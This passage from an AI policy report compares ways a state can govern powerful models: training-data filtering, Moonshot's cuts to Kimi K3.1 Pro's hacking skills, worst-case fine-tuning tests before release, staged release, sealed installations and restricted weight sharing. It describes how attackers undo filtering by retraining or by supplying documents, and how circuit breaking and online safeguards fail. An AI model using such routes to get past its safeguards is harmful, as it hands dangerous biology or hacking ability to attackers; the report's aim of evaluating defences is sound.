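The retraining took two GPUs about 17 hours, which would cost around $230 at the Korean price. Filtering withstood much more retraining than other safeguards had, but a well-funded group could spend thousands of times as much. The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that large might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

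A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a question and a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. None of the defences they tested worked when they both retrained a model and gave it the documents. An attacker who already has the right documents probably needs the model less, though the model could still help explain them.

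This weakness is useful to a state doing legitimate research. A public-health laboratory could run a filtered model on a disconnected network and give it access to a private library of virology papers. The sensitive material would then stay in the library and out of weights that anyone can download. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also suggests that specialised datasets may be easier to govern than models.

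National teams also need to filter their own text, with filter terms in their own language, because an English list would miss the same material in Polish. A team that adds 100 billion tokens of unfiltered national text to a filtered base model could restore what the model's developer removed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that cannot be separated

Moonshot AI tried a similar approach to limit its model's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as later training increased, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It could not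 undo the original pretraining, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3.

Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
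| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the remaining gain probably came from K3 getting better at programming in general.

The cuts did make one difference to attackers, which was to put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model on this test. The uncut version would have set a record for open models. But Moonshot designed the test, and on AISI's simulated networks K3.1 Pro was still the first open model to match Claude Mythos 5.

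*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In practice, the company aimed to keep them behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a weak standard, because a closed model with the same ability comes with filters and account monitoring, while people can run open weights without either. Mythos 5 had never been on general sale.

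Filtering works best on facts that few legitimate users need. A tax office loses nothing if its model knows little about dangerous viruses. But hacking depends on everyday programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out how it could fail, and writing a program to check. Removing all of these would make a model poor at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Open models will therefore probably keep getting better at hacking even if every developer filters its data, and defenders should plan for that.

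### Testing before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can also find out how dangerous the model could become. This requires more than testing the version to be released, because attackers can retrain it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

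Even after this training, gpt-oss remained less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High", the company's label for a model that could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier. OpenAI also judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biology capabilities already available in other open models.

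This is a much better test than counting refusals, and few attackers have OpenAI's skill at training models. But the result covers only the methods of 2025. If someone finds a better way to train or equip the model in 2027, OpenAI will not be able to withdraw the public weights.

OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether to publish the weights. METR (2025) reviewed the methods from outside but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's caution therefore did little to limit what attackers could download.

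Testing takes some time but does not reduce a state's control once the weights are released. Few national teams have the expertise to run such a test well, so a state that publishes its own model could ask a foreign safety institute to do it.

### Releasing in stages

*Beyond the Binary*, the 2025 report by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that how open a model is should depend on the evidence of its safety. Most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights. Some models might never become open.

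The thresholds would come mainly from government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues think formal international standards would take too long. They recommend that developers present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each precise claim. They also suggest pairing the institutes with security agencies, whose classified knowledge could improve the tests.

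The thresholds would be advice unless a developer's own government enforced them, because an institute in London cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. The institutes also have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, focuses on how AI performs in particular applications. A mid-sized state could contribute tests in its own language and, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes, favour suppliers whose products have been tested for safety.

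Releasing a model in stages could mean offering it first as a service and publishing the weights later. Moonshot AI did this with K3.1 Pro, but with a short gap between the stages. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the service in October and promised the weights within 12 days, by 4 November. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 came out about a month after the weights did. If Moonshot had waited 90 days, it could have taken the result into account.

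The wait would also have given defenders time to find and fix flaws, but only if the online service had safeguards. AISI met no refusals when it tested K3.1 Pro online, so attackers could have started using it on the first day. A useful first stage would block ordinary customers from using the model for attacks and give fuller access to software makers and national cybersecurity agencies.

A delay also makes the state's own models older. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, delaying every open release by three months would reduce the length of tasks the best open model can handle to about 69% of what it would otherwise be. Criminals would face the same reduction. Within the state, the loss would matter mainly to the cybersecurity agency, which is another reason to give such agencies early access.

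Staged release fails if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime or if someone steals the weights. It also achieves little if defenders install updates too slowly to benefit from the delay.

### Sealed installations of closed models

A state can run some closed models on its own soil without a network connection to the vendor. Google made its Gemini models generally available this way in August 2025 and named three Singaporean government agencies among the first customers. NATO signed a contract for Google's disconnected cloud that November. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral to run the company's models on French infrastructure. OpenAI has installed a model at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, though it is easier for a company to trust its own government with the weights than a foreign one.

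Such an installation needs two sets of keys. The state encrypts its files with its own keys so that the vendor's engineers cannot read the files during maintenance. The vendor encrypts the weights so that the state cannot copy them, and relies on confidential computing to protect them while the model runs. The machines cannot fetch a key from the vendor each time they start, so the key to the weights has to be stored on site in a tamper-resistant device. A vendor is unlikely to give the state direct access to this key, because the state could then extract the model.

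Confidential computing, which normally protects a customer from the owner of the machines, is used here to protect the vendor from the customer. The customer has the physical access that the 2025 attacks on these chips required, so a capable intelligence service could probably extract the weights eventually. The vendor may be better protected by the state's knowledge that it would not get the next model if it were caught.

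Staff bring in updates on a disk or through a one-way data link. They can test a new version on the ministry's own work before installing it, so nobody abroad can suddenly change the model.

The licence's expiry terms determine how easily the vendor can still end the service. The software may need a signed licence file with an end date, after which it stops. Terms vary by product. As of 2025, Microsoft's standard Azure Local servers had to contact the company at least every 30 days. If they did not, existing virtual machines kept running but customers could not create new ones. Microsoft sells a separate version for disconnected sites. Public announcements of AI contracts rarely include such terms, so a state has to negotiate them itself.

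A state that renews a 12-month licence once a year could be left with one day of service if an export order arrives the day before renewal. If it instead gets a new 12-month licence every three months, it always has at least nine months left. An installation licensed this way would have kept working throughout the 19-day shutdown of June 2026. A state should also ask for the right to keep using its last version if an export ban blocks renewal, though a vendor subject to American law might not be allowed to honour that promise.

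A sealed installation keeps the weights from criminals unless somebody steals them. It also gives the state a more capable model than it could download, although vendors may hold back their newest models. But the state cannot inspect the weights for hidden faults, and it can adapt the model only as far as the vendor's tools allow.

The vendor also gives up most of its ability to detect misuse. If an official used the model to attack a foreign network or to track the government's critics, only the state's own logs would record it. An independent auditor inside the country could review those logs without sending them abroad. The audit would be of little use if the government controlled the auditor, so vendors still need to choose carefully which governments they supply.

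### Sharing weights with approved holders

Under a restricted sharing scheme, approved states or institutions would receive usable weights, which they could inspect, retrain and keep. This would give them nearly as much control as a public release, but criminals could get the weights only through a leak. Members of a joint training project would have this access to its weights from the start.

Özcan and colleagues take medical databases such as UK Biobank as their model, because these give sensitive data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. But most researchers now analyse UK Biobank's data on its own platform instead of downloading it. That is closer to a sandbox, in which the institution keeps the only copy and can cut off users who break the rules.

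An early attempt to restrict downloads of an AI model failed. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, someone posted a copy that anyone could download. Meta's checks were light compared with what governments would demand for a dangerous model, but it took only one careless or dishonest holder to make the weights public.

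The risk grows with each additional copy. If each holder has the same independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* holders loses them within *t* years is:

**chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)**

The table uses *p* = 2%, which is only an illustration.

| Holders | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance of a leak within five months |
|---|---|---|
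| 1 | 2% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% |
| 30 | 45% | 22% |

Open models took about five months to match Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Once open models have caught up, a leak of the older model would add little risk, so the holders do not have to protect it forever. Until then, the real risk could be much higher than the table shows, because thieves look for the holder with the worst security. A small group of holders with strict inspections would therefore be safer than a large one, but it would leave out more states.

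Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits could leave most of the world without access to some models. Governments deciding who qualifies might also favour allies over the most secure holders. The withdrawn American chip rule of 2025 put Switzerland, Singapore and Poland in the second tier. States left out would have a strong reason to build on Chinese open models, and they would lack the best tools for defending themselves against attackers.

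Members could reduce this harm by using the model to search widely used software for flaws and sending the fixes to everyone. Excluded states could also bring their own code to a sandbox for checking. These measures would make excluded states safer but would not give them control.

Restricted sharing remains mostly a proposal. Companies have little reason to agree to it, since the weights are their most valuable property and a single leak would let competitors use them. Governments would probably have to pay companies a great deal or fund the model's development themselves.

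### How the four arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Control for the state | Capability | Misuse it prevents | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Full control of the model | Little loss outside the filtered subject | Most promising for biology; little effect on hacking | In use, but large filtered models need more testing |
| Testing and staged release | Full control once the weights are out | Behind the frontier by the usual lag plus any delay | Stops or delays the most dangerous releases if developers comply | Developers test voluntarily; no common thresholds |
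| Sealed closed model | Strong over data; the vendor can end the service slowly | Near the frontier | Keeps weights from criminals; does not stop misuse by the state | On sale |
| Weights for approved holders | Nearly full for members; none for others | Up to the frontier | Keeps weights from criminals until a leak | Proposal |

A state can use more than one of these approaches. Filtering and staged release mainly limit what attackers can download, and a state can benefit from them without doing anything. Sealed models and restricted sharing can give it abilities that developers would otherwise keep to themselves.

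### A mix for one state

A hypothetical European state has 200,000 civil servants, most of whom need help with letters, summaries and translation. The state is friendly with Washington but had to wait for access to the best models in 2026. Its tax office has files that no foreign court should be able to demand. Its cybersecurity agency needs a model close to the frontier, and a public-health laboratory studies dangerous viruses. The state also wants to publish a model in its national language.

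Open-weight models are enough for the offices. The state can send 90% of requests to a small model and the rest to a large one, for about $2.8 million a year by the earlier estimate. The tax office can run the small model on its own disconnected network, which would probably need only one more GPU.

The cybersecurity agency has the strongest case for a sealed closed model. If the model fits on a rack of 72 GPUs, the hardware and electricity would cost $1.4–2.0 million a year over four years, plus a licence fee. The agency should insist on quarterly renewals of a 12-month licence and ask for a version that does not refuse defensive work.

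As a backup, the agency can keep K3.1 Pro on a separate eight-GPU server for another $160,000–220,000 a year. If the US government blocked renewals, the agency would have at least nine months to find another supplier and could use K3.1 Pro, which already matches Mythos 5, in the meantime.

The laboratory can use an open model trained on filtered data, together with its own library of papers. If no filtered model is good enough, a sealed model would be the next choice. The laboratory should not fine-tune an open model on its most sensitive material and publish the result, because this would defeat the purpose of filtering.

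For the national-language model, the state can adapt a public base model and filter the 100 billion tokens it adds. Running the filter would cost a few hundred dollars in computing, but building a term list and training a classifier in the national language would take some months of expert work. Before publication, a partner's safety institute could check that the adapted model is no more dangerous than its base, a test that an ordinary language model should pass easily.

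This mix costs about $4.4–5.0 million a year, excluding the licence fee, the agency's staff and the national model. The state does not need restricted weight sharing, and joining a scheme would require it to guard weights that foreign intelligence services want to steal. A sandbox would suit the state better if one became available.

The state's needs also affect what it should ask for abroad. Only its cybersecurity agency needs near-frontier ability, and new open releases are not the agency's main source of it. The state can therefore support a 90-day delay between a powerful model's launch and the release of its weights, as long as the agency has access during the delay. A state that no American vendor would supply with a sealed model would lose more from the delay, because its defenders would depend on the open release.
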